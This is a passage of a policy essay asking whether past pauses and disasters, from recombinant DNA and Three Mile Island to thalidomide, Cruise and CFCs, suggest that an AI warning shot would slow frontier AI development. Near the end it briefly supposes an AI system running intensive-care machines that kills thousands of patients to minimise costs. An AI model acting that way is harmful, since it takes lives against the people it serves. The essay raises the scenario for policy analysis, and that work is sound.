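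A July 2026 policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, 19 months after scientists warned about them. Scientists still disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage, according to 虎嗅网. Restraint was easy in this case because nobody was expected to be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, and officials could add a footnote to a policy on dangerous microbes that they were already writing.

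### What made stopping possible

In the successful halts of 1974 and 2012, only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and the leading ones joined in. The scientists had also described fairly precisely which experiments should stop. This let them continue most of their work and made it easier to tell whether someone was cheating.

Public funding mattered too. A government that pays for most of a field can stop much of its work by withholding money, without passing a law, as the United States did in 2014 and 2025. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so they should be as easy to bring together as the flu researchers were. But they have their own money, so a government has much less of this power over them.

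The commercial stakes were also small. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* noted that the new techniques had "as yet" no practical application. A scientist who waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery, but not a business worth billions. If Boyer had founded Genentech two years earlier, he might still have signed Berg's letter, but he would have had investors to answer to and more to lose.

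The halts were also easier to accept because they were supposed to be short or to last only until a review, but most lasted longer than planned.

| Halt | Expected length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a meeting early in 1975 | Seven months, longer for the riskiest experiments |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | One year |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Less than a year | Three years and two months |
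| US suspension, 2025 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | At least 16 months |

The delays gave governments time to write safety rules, which supporters of a pause would welcome. But they also give anyone asked to accept a short pause reason to doubt that it will stay short. A frontier developer would have to consider that before agreeing to stop for six months, especially if a rival had not agreed to any pause.

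## Have accidents and proven harms slowed other industries?

The biologists who paused their experiments had little money at stake. Companies that sold reactors, petrol, medicines and cars had far more to lose, as frontier AI developers do, and most of them slowed down only after people had been hurt. Some accidents slowed a whole industry, while others stopped only one company or country and its rivals carried on. American nuclear power, the most famous example, was already in decline years before the Three Mile Island accident.

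### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The building kept in nearly all the radiation, and the accident caused no known deaths. Nobody ordered another American reactor for decades. Many people therefore blame the accident for the industry's decline, and some expect an AI accident to have a similar effect. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a collection of official US statistics, gives the numbers:

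| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | 81 | 0 | 50 |
| 1970–1974 | 143 | 16 | 59 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | 2 |

Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 4 in 1975, four years before the accident. Electricity companies eventually cancelled 124 reactors, 53 of them by the end of 1978.

The companies mostly needed fewer power stations than they had expected. American electricity demand grew about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, but only about 3 percent a year from the late 1970s, after the oil crises (Koomey and Hultman, 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*). For example, a company with 10 gigawatts of power stations would need almost 20 gigawatts after ten years of 7 percent growth. At 3 percent it would need only 13.4, so it could drop plans for about six large reactors.

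Companies reacted quickly, postponing about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because of weak finances and lower demand forecasts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They normally aimed to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand required, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more.

Reactors were also proving expensive. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) says that companies had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity before the first full-scale plants were running, so they had little idea what a plant would cost. Interest rates then rose to about 20 percent around 1980, which was especially bad for nuclear plants because they cost a lot to build and little to run.

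Three Mile Island therefore can't have caused the collapse in orders, but it may have stopped reactors that companies had ordered but not started building. The official totals imply that at least 31 uncancelled reactors were still waiting for a construction permit at the end of 1978. Only two of them later got a permit. The regulator also issued no operating licences in 1979, and its new safety rules raised costs and caused delays at plants already under construction.

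Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, compared construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found that Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States but none worldwide. This fits the official figures, because she measured construction, not orders. But it is hard to separate the accident's effect in one country from other changes there at about the same time. Weak demand would probably have stopped many of the 31 reactors anyway.

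The American fleet kept growing after the 1979 accident, from 69 working reactors at the end of that year to 112 in 1990, as companies finished plants they had ordered long before. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident halted the fleet's growth, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but an industry that had received 13 orders in four years was not on its way to building that many.

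Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes together mattered more than the accident. They point out that France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without an accident of this kind. They seem to be right about the collapse in orders. It is harder to say whether companies would have started ordering again in the 1980s without the accident, because it also damaged public trust in an industry that had promised such accidents could not happen.

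### Chernobyl and the problem of delay

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 killed about 30 people within months and spread radioactive material across much of Europe.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that the number of working reactors grew much more slowly after the Chernobyl accident. The average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before, and the average democracy added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer.

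These figures probably overstate Chernobyl's effect. A reactor takes at least five years to build, so the number that opened in 1987 depended mainly on decisions made in the 1970s. In the United States, growth would have stopped around 1990 even without Chernobyl, because the last reactors were ordered in 1978. Worldwide, construction starts had already peaked at 44 in 1976, according to *No Signs of a Nuclear Renaissance*, a fact sheet from the Austrian government ministry BMK.

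Construction starts are a better measure because governments and companies can change them quickly. Csereklyei found that Chernobyl reduced them worldwide, though the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. So Chernobyl slowed nuclear power, although the industry was already shrinking in several countries.

There is also good evidence about how the Chernobyl accident changed politics. Rain brought down much more fallout in some parts of Sweden than in others, which created something close to an experiment. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared these areas and found that voters in the high-fallout ones were more likely to support the Green Party, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power.

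Coal, oil and gas companies were also rich competitors of nuclear power, and they clearly gained when governments restricted it. Makarin and colleagues studied votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress and found that members who received more money from fossil fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. This doesn't prove that donations changed how members voted, because companies may have given money to members who were already changing their minds. Few industries would gain as directly from slower progress in frontier AI as fossil fuel companies did from restrictions on nuclear power.

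Countries that voted against nuclear power after an accident did not always give it up. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum and decided to close all its reactors by 2010. It then allowed companies to load fuel into new reactors (an earlier version of Csereklyei's study, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, 2013). Sweden still uses nuclear power. Italy held a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and did shut down all four of its plants.

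### Germany left and China waited

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Germany and China both reacted within days, but their later policies differed sharply.

Germany began its exit from nuclear power long before the Fukushima accident. In 2002 it banned new reactors and limited existing ones to an average life of about 32 years. A new government extended their lives in December 2010, then suspended the extension on 14 March 2011, after Fukushima. By August, eight of the 17 reactors had lost permission to operate and parliament had cancelled the extension, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a history from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023.

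The newest German reactors had opened in the late 1980s, so the 2002 plan would have closed them in the early 2020s anyway. Fukushima led Germany to return to roughly that end date, after the law of December 2010 had pushed it back by about a decade.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) found that when Germany closed reactors early after Fukushima, coal power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The estimated cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from the extra coal killed people. Policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out was worth it.

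China stopped approving new reactors within days of the accident and suspended four it had already approved. But companies continued to build the other 25 approved reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Three Chinese reactor projects underway*. On 24 October 2012, 19 months later, the government announced a return to normal construction.

China's return to "normal" nuclear construction was slower than its earlier pace. Officials had talked of as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015. *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan, 2012) reported that they now planned to approve only a few, all on the coast and to the highest safety standards. China had started building ten reactors in 2010. It started none in 2014, according to WISE International, and two in 2016, according to Dawn, which also cites the rising cost of nuclear power.

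Before the accident, China was expected to reach 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2015, five years ahead of its official target (NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*). It got there in 2018, still two years ahead of the target. The 19-month pause and the stricter rules that followed therefore seem to have delayed it by about three years.

In July 2026, China was building 37 of the world's 77 reactors under construction, according to the IAEA's *Under Construction*. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94 percent of the reactors started in the past decade had Chinese or Russian designs. Western countries invented much of this technology and then largely stopped building reactors. High costs explain a good part of that, so accidents alone did not cause the industry's shift to China and Russia.

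### Leaded petrol came back after a year

In the early 1920s, General Motors found that a compound called tetraethyl lead made engines run more smoothly. A chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that the compound could be a serious menace to public health, but leaded petrol went on sale four months later.

Bent (1925), in *Tetraethyl Lead Fatal to Makers*, counted eight deaths and 300 other poisonings among workers making the petrol additive at a du Pont plant in New Jersey over 18 months, and five deaths at a Standard Oil plant in October 1924. Time reported that frightened health authorities in parts of New Jersey and New York banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, stopped selling it while the government investigated.

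Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the additive's effect, said the defence would rest largely on the experience of huge sales with no bad effects (The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925)). This was a weak argument because a slow poison can harm many people for years before anyone notices. Many experts made this point at the government's one-day hearing on 20 May, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. But a committee then studied about 250 drivers and garage workers for a few months and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed that year.

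The companies producing leaded gasoline had made their factories safer, so workers stopped dying in ways that reached the newspapers. But exhaust fumes still contained lead, which damages children's brains. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that scientists, courts and regulators took another fifty years to have any effect, and that executives had falsely claimed there was no alternative.

Lead poisoning was only one of the reasons leaded petrol declined. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins them, so oil companies had to sell unleaded petrol regardless of any concern about children's health. Later studies of the harm helped speed up the withdrawal. The United States banned leaded petrol for road cars in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021.

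### What the thalidomide law did to new drugs

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often without fully formed arms or legs. The company withdrew the drug in November 1961.

Americans mostly escaped thalidomide's harms because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data and never approved the drug. Her story reached the newspapers in July 1962. In October, President Kennedy signed a law that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it.

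Congress could act so fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill, which had stalled. He was mainly worried about high prices and drugs that didn't work. Thalidomide was a reason to demand better safety tests, but the rule that companies must prove a drug works came largely from Kefauver's earlier campaign.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how the 1962 US drug amendments had affected the number of new drugs. American companies had introduced about 40 a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Based on the growth of the drug market, Peltzman predicted that they would have kept introducing about 40 a year without the law. He therefore attributed nearly the whole drop to the law, and concluded that it harmed patients on balance.

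His critics had three good replies. The number of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s, so some of the drop would have happened anyway. Some of the missing drugs were no loss, since the FDA later found that roughly 1,050 of the approximately 3,400 pre-1962 products it reviewed did not work. New drugs had also become rarer in other countries.

In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain to estimate how much the American drug law passed after thalidomide had raised the cost of developing drugs. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold without the law, then the law doubled the cost of developing a drug. Britain had also tightened its rules after thalidomide, though less strictly,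 so the true effect of regulation may be larger.

The law almost certainly slowed the introduction of new drugs, but by less than Peltzman thought. This is also the clearest case here of a disaster permanently slowing a whole industry. The law applied to every company that wanted to sell in the American market, so no company could gain an advantage there by being less careful.

### One driverless car company stops and another expands

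On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the human safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing everywhere, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there.

Uber returned to public roads nine months after the crash, on a much smaller scale. That same month Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, launched a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, a few miles from the crash site. Uber gave up its driverless car division in 2020. The crash had damaged the programme, which was also expensive and behind Waymo's.

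On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

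Waymo kept its permits, and Cruise's customers in San Francisco could switch to it. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Each accident therefore did great damage to the company responsible but little visible damage to the industry. Formal models of racing predict this pattern when people blame an accident on one company's carelessness rather than on the technology.

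Regulators may well have been right to treat the companies differently, because Waymo's cars had a better safety record and punishing only careless companies gives all of them a reason to be careful. But expecting an accident at one AI company to slow frontier AI development requires a reason to think the others would stop too.

### CFCs and the search for a substitute

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974, before anyone had measured any damage to the ozone layer, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

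Americans began to buy fewer spray cans within a year or so, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all of them. Replacing CFCs in spray cans was easy because other gases and hand pumps worked just as well and often cost less, but replacing them in refrigerators was harder. Companies used more CFCs in products other than spray cans, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely.

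In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists did not prove that CFCs caused the hole until months later. By 1992, governments had agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996.

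Substitutes for CFCs were important to this success, but companies still had to develop them. DuPont said in 1986 that it could produce them in about five years if regulation created a market. Companies would not develop expensive new gases while the old ones were cheap and legal, and governments were reluctant to ban the old ones without replacements. The treaty solved both problems by setting a deadline. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a country could not easily profit by staying out.

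Frontier AI has no substitute in this sense. The closest equivalent is a safeguard that leaves a model almost as useful as before, such as the filters Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4.

### Famous cases and false alarms

All these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People are more likely to remember a disaster that someone had predicted than a warning that no disaster followed, and an accident that changed the law than one that didn't.

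The best-known collection of ignored warnings, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, has the same selection problem. The first volume (2001) includes only cases in which people had early evidence of harm and did nothing, so it cannot show how often society acts too late. The second volume (2013) is more varied, and PreventionWeb notes that five of its stories illustrate the benefits of a quick response.

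The agency also looked for cases of needless precaution. For the first volume, it asked industry representatives for examples but received no suitable ones. For the second, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. The paper counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and scientists were later at least 67 percent confident that the risk did not exist.

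Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms: the feared American swine flu epidemic of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease Southern corn leaf blight. The risk was real in about a third of the cases, and the evidence was still unclear in another third. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation and cases in which regulators had exchanged one risk for another.

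This is good evidence that critics exaggerate how often regulators act on imaginary dangers, but it doesn't mean that 84 of 88 warnings were right. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children, but Hansen and Tickner leave it out of their four false alarms because no regulator acted on it. They put mobile phones among the unclear cases, and a review commissioned by the World Health Organization has since found no link between phones and brain cancer.

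False alarms can cause harm too. The American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against the 1976 swine flu. The epidemic never came, but the campaign led to some deaths.

By contrast, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) against the idea that people always build a technology if it is valuable enough. She lists technologies that she thinks people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and some medical research.

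One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The FDA banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s because several children in a small 1960s trial had developed rheumatic fever after vaccination. If a vaccine would have worked, the ban may have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

Grace also points out that countries have not needed a treaty to avoid cloning people, although she thinks cloning would make them more competitive. She believes economic pressure is weaker than most people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

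Her list refutes the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology. It is less helpful for estimating how likely people are to give one up, because she presents the examples as guesses and chose them to make this point. Some examples also have other explanations. Nuclear energy was expensive, and a cloned child would take about twenty years to become economically useful.

The most profitable technologies on the list went ahead in at least one country. France banned fracking in 2011, while the United States used it to become the world's largest producer of gas. Farmers grow very few genetically modified crops in Europe but a great many in North and South America. Frontier AI is more like these technologies than like cloning, since the profits are large and competitors are close behind.

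Nobody has a complete list of technological warnings, so nobody knows what share of them led to a slowdown.

### The cases compared

In the cases in the table, officials usually acted within days or weeks when companies already needed a licence. California could suspend Cruise's permits because it had issued them. With leaded petrol and CFCs, governments first had to create the power to intervene, and took years or decades to act. No government requires a licence to train a frontier AI model.

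Having a substitute for a harmful product also helped, but it was not enough by itself. Petrol companies had alternatives to lead in 1925 but ignored them for half a century because lead was more profitable and nobody forced them to switch.

| Case | Harm | From warning to action | What slowed | For how long | Was there a substitute? | Did rivals abroad gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown, no known deaths | Months | US reactor construction | About 30 years, largely for other reasons | Coal and gas | Eventually, China and Russia |
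| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, many later cancers | About a year and a half in Italy | New reactors in many countries | 10 to 30 years in some regions | Coal and gas | Eventually, China and Russia |
| Fukushima, 2011: Germany | Meltdowns, mass evacuation | Three days | All German reactors | Permanently | Coal and imports | Sellers of electricity did |
| Fukushima, 2011: China | The same | Days | Approvals of new reactors | 19 months, then a slower pace | Mostly coal | Not noticeably |
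| Leaded petrol | At least 13 dead workers, then widespread lead poisoning | Three years to the sales halt, about 50 to the phase-out | Sales | One year, then permanently | Yes | No |
| Thalidomide | About 10,000 disabled children | 11 months | All new drugs in the US | Permanently | Other sedatives | Some drugs reached patients abroad first |
| Uber, 2018 | One death | Days | Uber's tests | Nine months, then at a smaller scale | Human drivers and Waymo | A domestic rival did |
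| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | 22 days | Cruise's robotaxis | Permanently | Human drivers and Waymo | A domestic rival did |
| CFCs | Loss of ozone | Four years to the US spray-can ban, 13 to the treaty | CFC production | Permanently | Yes for spray cans, later for other uses | No, because the treaty restricted trade |

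## Would a larger AI disaster slow development?

The incidents of summer 2026 hurt nobody and slowed frontier development by weeks at most. Many people who want AI to slow down expect a disaster with deaths or enormous losses to have a much larger effect. Past disasters suggest that such an event would probably bring new rules, but those rules are less certain to slow development of the most capable models or to come in time.

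### The argument from COVID-19

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt frontier development, argued that governments would respond badly to an AI warning shot because they had responded badly to the pandemic. His argument has four premises:

- COVID-19 should have been a warning about risky virus research, even if nobody knew whether a laboratory had caused it.
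- Restricting that research should have been easy, because only a few scientists wanted to do it and governments often paid for it.
- Governments did not restrict it.
- Restricting AI will be harder, because companies expect to make fortunes from it and the danger is more abstract.

The claim that governments did nothing was fair in 2022, but the United States stopped funding such research in 2025. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated the argument in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They acknowledged in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, but said there had been little or no global coordination.

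The new American policy weakens the argument only somewhat, because it came five years after the pandemic began. Amodei estimates that the period in which slowing AI would be most useful might last less than a year. If he is right, a response as slow as the one to COVID-19 would do little good.

COVID-19 was also probably not an easy test, since experts disagreed about its cause. Soares could reply that even a small chance of a laboratory accident justified a ban, given how little the research had achieved. That is a good argument about what governments should have done, but it doesn't show how they would react to a disaster with an undisputed cause.

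Governments have sometimes restricted things that people wanted much more than virologists wanted their experiments, including nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The United States and the Soviet Union had a strong interest in keeping other countries from getting them, however, and they kept their own. To slow frontier AI, the United States and China would have to restrict their own development.

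Soares was writing about governments, and some readers objected that a warning shot could instead persuade developers to take alignment more seriously. This is closer to what happened in 2026, when some developers slowed down a little and Congress passed no AI legislation.

### The argument from Three Mile Island

The LessWrong post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* replies to the writer David Chapman, who had made a similar comparison with COVID-19. It argues that people see a disease as a natural misfortune but look for someone to blame after an industrial accident. Because large technology companies are already unpopular, the post predicts that if one of their AI systems killed millions of people, politicians would compete to condemn the company and Congress would create a regulator like the one for medicines. Its main example is Three Mile Island, which it says led to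 rules that made new American reactors uneconomic, although no deaths were conclusively linked to the accident.

The nuclear accident is a weak example, because reactor orders had collapsed years before it. An accident is more likely to stop an industry that is already in trouble, but AI developers have more demand than their chips can serve.

Blaming one company can also help its competitors, as it helped Waymo after Uber's and Cruise's accidents. The post plausibly predicts that the AI company responsible would at least close its own AI research. But the disaster would curtail the whole field only if people also blamed the technology.

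The Deepwater Horizon accident is a better example for the post's argument. In April 2010 the oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge spill. Most people blamed BP, which was drilling the well, but within weeks the US government halted deepwater drilling by every company. It could act quickly because the companies needed permits. It lifted the ban that October. Oil production in the Gulf fell by about a fifth by 2013, then reached a new record in 2016. A disaster at one company can therefore stop its competitors too, even in a rich industry, though perhaps only briefly.

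According to the post, the response to an AI disaster would probably be unwise, like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included new security agencies and "a war in the wrong country". One commenter expects cumbersome rules to stop the most advanced projects, after which other developers would build AGI abroad or in secret. If the countries with the most careful developers adopted the strictest rules, a disaster could delay dangerous AI but also make that AI more dangerous.

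Both sides may be using the wrong comparisons. *Warning shots a theory* argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, so politicians who understood this would not wait for a first disaster, as they could with most other dangers. Nuclear war is a partial test of this idea, because it too could have killed the leaders deciding whether to prevent it. The Cuban missile crisis frightened them into negotiating, but the test ban that followed did little to slow weapons development. Politicians would also have to believe in the danger before acting on it, and President Trump apparently does not.

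### How a disaster becomes a law

Political scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examines focusing events, which put a problem on the political agenda. Birkland defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that harm or could harm a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. As a result, officials and industries have little time to decide how to present the event before everyone is discussing it.

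Birkland found that disasters causing similar damage can have very different political effects, depending on who is organised to make use of them. After American earthquakes, scientists and engineers could press for better building standards and more research. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so Congress spent more of its time on relief for victims.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people involved in US health and transport policy, explains why preparation matters. Kingdon found that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently. Specialists may work on a proposal for years without any politician taking an interest. When a disaster or an election makes action possible, a "policy window" opens, and someone has to connect the proposal to the problem before it closes. The window may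 close because the news moves on, officials feel they have done something, or nobody has a workable proposal.

Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, the president signed a law that made shipowners liable for more of the damage and required new tankers to have double hulls. Congress could act fairly quickly because it had already been debating much of the law, as it had with the drug law that followed thalidomide. The law made tankers safer but did not reduce the amount of oil they carried. An AI disaster could likewise lead to better monitoring of AI agents while the most capable models kept improving as fast as before.

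A prepared group can also use a disaster to advance a goal only loosely related to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the September 2001 attacks and then used the attacks as an excuse, even though Iraq was largely unconnected to them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence might similarly use an accident with a much weaker AI system, and so might people who want more military AI.

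These examples are weak evidence of how often disasters change policy, because people remember the ones that did. To avoid this problem, Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries over eight years. They found that countries with more frequent or more severe natural disasters were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. This only partly supports the sceptics, because there is no company to blame for an earthquake, which is the difference emphasised in the reply to Chapman.

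There is little evidence about AI disasters in particular. The main opinion polls on slowing AI asked what people wanted at the time, not what they would want after a disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists which kinds of warning shot lead to effective change as an open research question. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that many people talk about the possibility of a warning shot, but almost nobody is working on what to do if one happens.

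### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

An analysis posted on LessWrong in August 2026 turns similar ideas into a checklist of eight conditions. A warning shot succeeds, by its definition, only if it leads to effective action against the danger of superintelligence, a more demanding standard than getting a law passed. The table applies the conditions to that summer's incidents.

| Condition | What it requires | Did the summer 2026 incidents meet it? |
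|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Yes, it happened |
| Timely | People can still act on it | Probably |
| Visceral | People notice it and feel its impact | Mostly not, since nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal |
| Sudden | The impact comes within a short time | Partly, since OpenAI disclosed more cases in September |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed | For most people, but not for the OpenAI employees who had warned of it |
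| Attributed to AI | People accept that AI was involved | Yes |
| Causes backlash | People want less AI development, not more | Among some employees and executives, but not investors or Trump |
| Response available | A credible proposal is ready and has well-placed supporters | Partly |

The last condition was only partly met because companies were better prepared than governments. OpenAI already had a rule for models with Critical abilities, which it could apply in August. In Washington, senators were promoting several competing bills. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help developing tools for slowing development, which implies that the tools were not ready.

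The analysis also judges several larger disasters that people often mention, and finds problems with all of them.

A pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but investigators might never prove that AI helped cause it. Someone who used AI to design a virus could spread the work across several accounts and models, or use a model that no company monitors. An AI company might also have deleted the relevant records or prefer to hide them. Even with proof, many people would want more AI to help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing it.

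**Military uses.** The public seldom sees how armed forces use AI in command, and the technology has spread gradually. Maven, an American system that helps select targets, has been in use for years and has an estimated 80,000 users. Armed robots would be more shocking, especially if police used them against crowds in a rich democracy. But people might blame the police or the robot's manufacturer rather than frontier AI developers. A country that saw what AI could do in war would also have a strong reason to want more of it, particularly if using robots meant that fewer of its soldiers died.

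**Cyberattacks.** An attack that cut off water or electricity would affect people directly, and investigators would probably find that AI had been involved. But people already expect cyberattacks, and if attacks increased gradually, there might never be one decisive moment. The obvious response is also to give defenders better AI. Public attention seems to depend more on visible disruption than on technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the field remember it. In 2021 a ransom attack on the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems led its operator to stop deliveries, and Americans queued for petrol.

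The analysis concludes that there may well never be a warning shot that brings an adequate response, and that governments should act without waiting for one. The number of conditions it lists makes this conclusion plausible. If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of all eight being met would be only 17 percent.

But past warnings have succeeded without meeting all of these conditions. The ozone hole was neither visceral nor sudden in the everyday sense, since nobody could see it or had obviously been hurt by it, yet governments signed a treaty a little over two years after scientists reported it. The summer's incidents also changed some companies' behaviour without injuring anyone. Executives who know the technology may take a near miss seriously without seeing people hurt. The conditions are better treated as helpful than as necessary,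 and their importance depends on whose behaviour has to change.

Attribution may be the hardest to achieve in a deadly accident. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system controlling intensive care machines that kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and some families might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

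Elmore concludes that campaigners must teach people beforehand what an AI disaster would mean and what to do about it. She opposes hoping for disasters, and thinks campaigners should be doing this work anyway. Her view agrees with Kingdon's, except that she wants to prepare the public, while he was mainly concerned with specialists and politicians.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky has argued since 2017 that no event short of AGI itself will make people agree that AGI is near. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students,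 nobody reported it.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so each tries to seem calm and takes the others' calm as reassurance. A fire alarm solves this even though most alarms are false. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent, because experts could always dispute what a particular advance meant. People who planned to start worrying later would therefore keep putting it off.

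He also expected institutions that ignored earlier evidence to handle later evidence badly, which he calls the law of continued failure. In his example, a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number will not become competent when thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. On this view, a disaster mainly helps institutions that were already doing nearly everything right. In their 2025 companion page, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI developers with NASA, which lost three astronauts in a fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause and fix it, whereas AI developers mostly retrain a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less.

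Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment probably makes people react too weakly to danger, but doubts that they need an alarm. Real fire alarms do not work as Yudkowsky describes. Grace mentions a video of a similar experiment in which a person surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. When a British department store caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died had been in its restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Concern usually grows without a single decisive signal. Evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few brave ones speak up early, which makes speaking up less embarrassing for those who follow.

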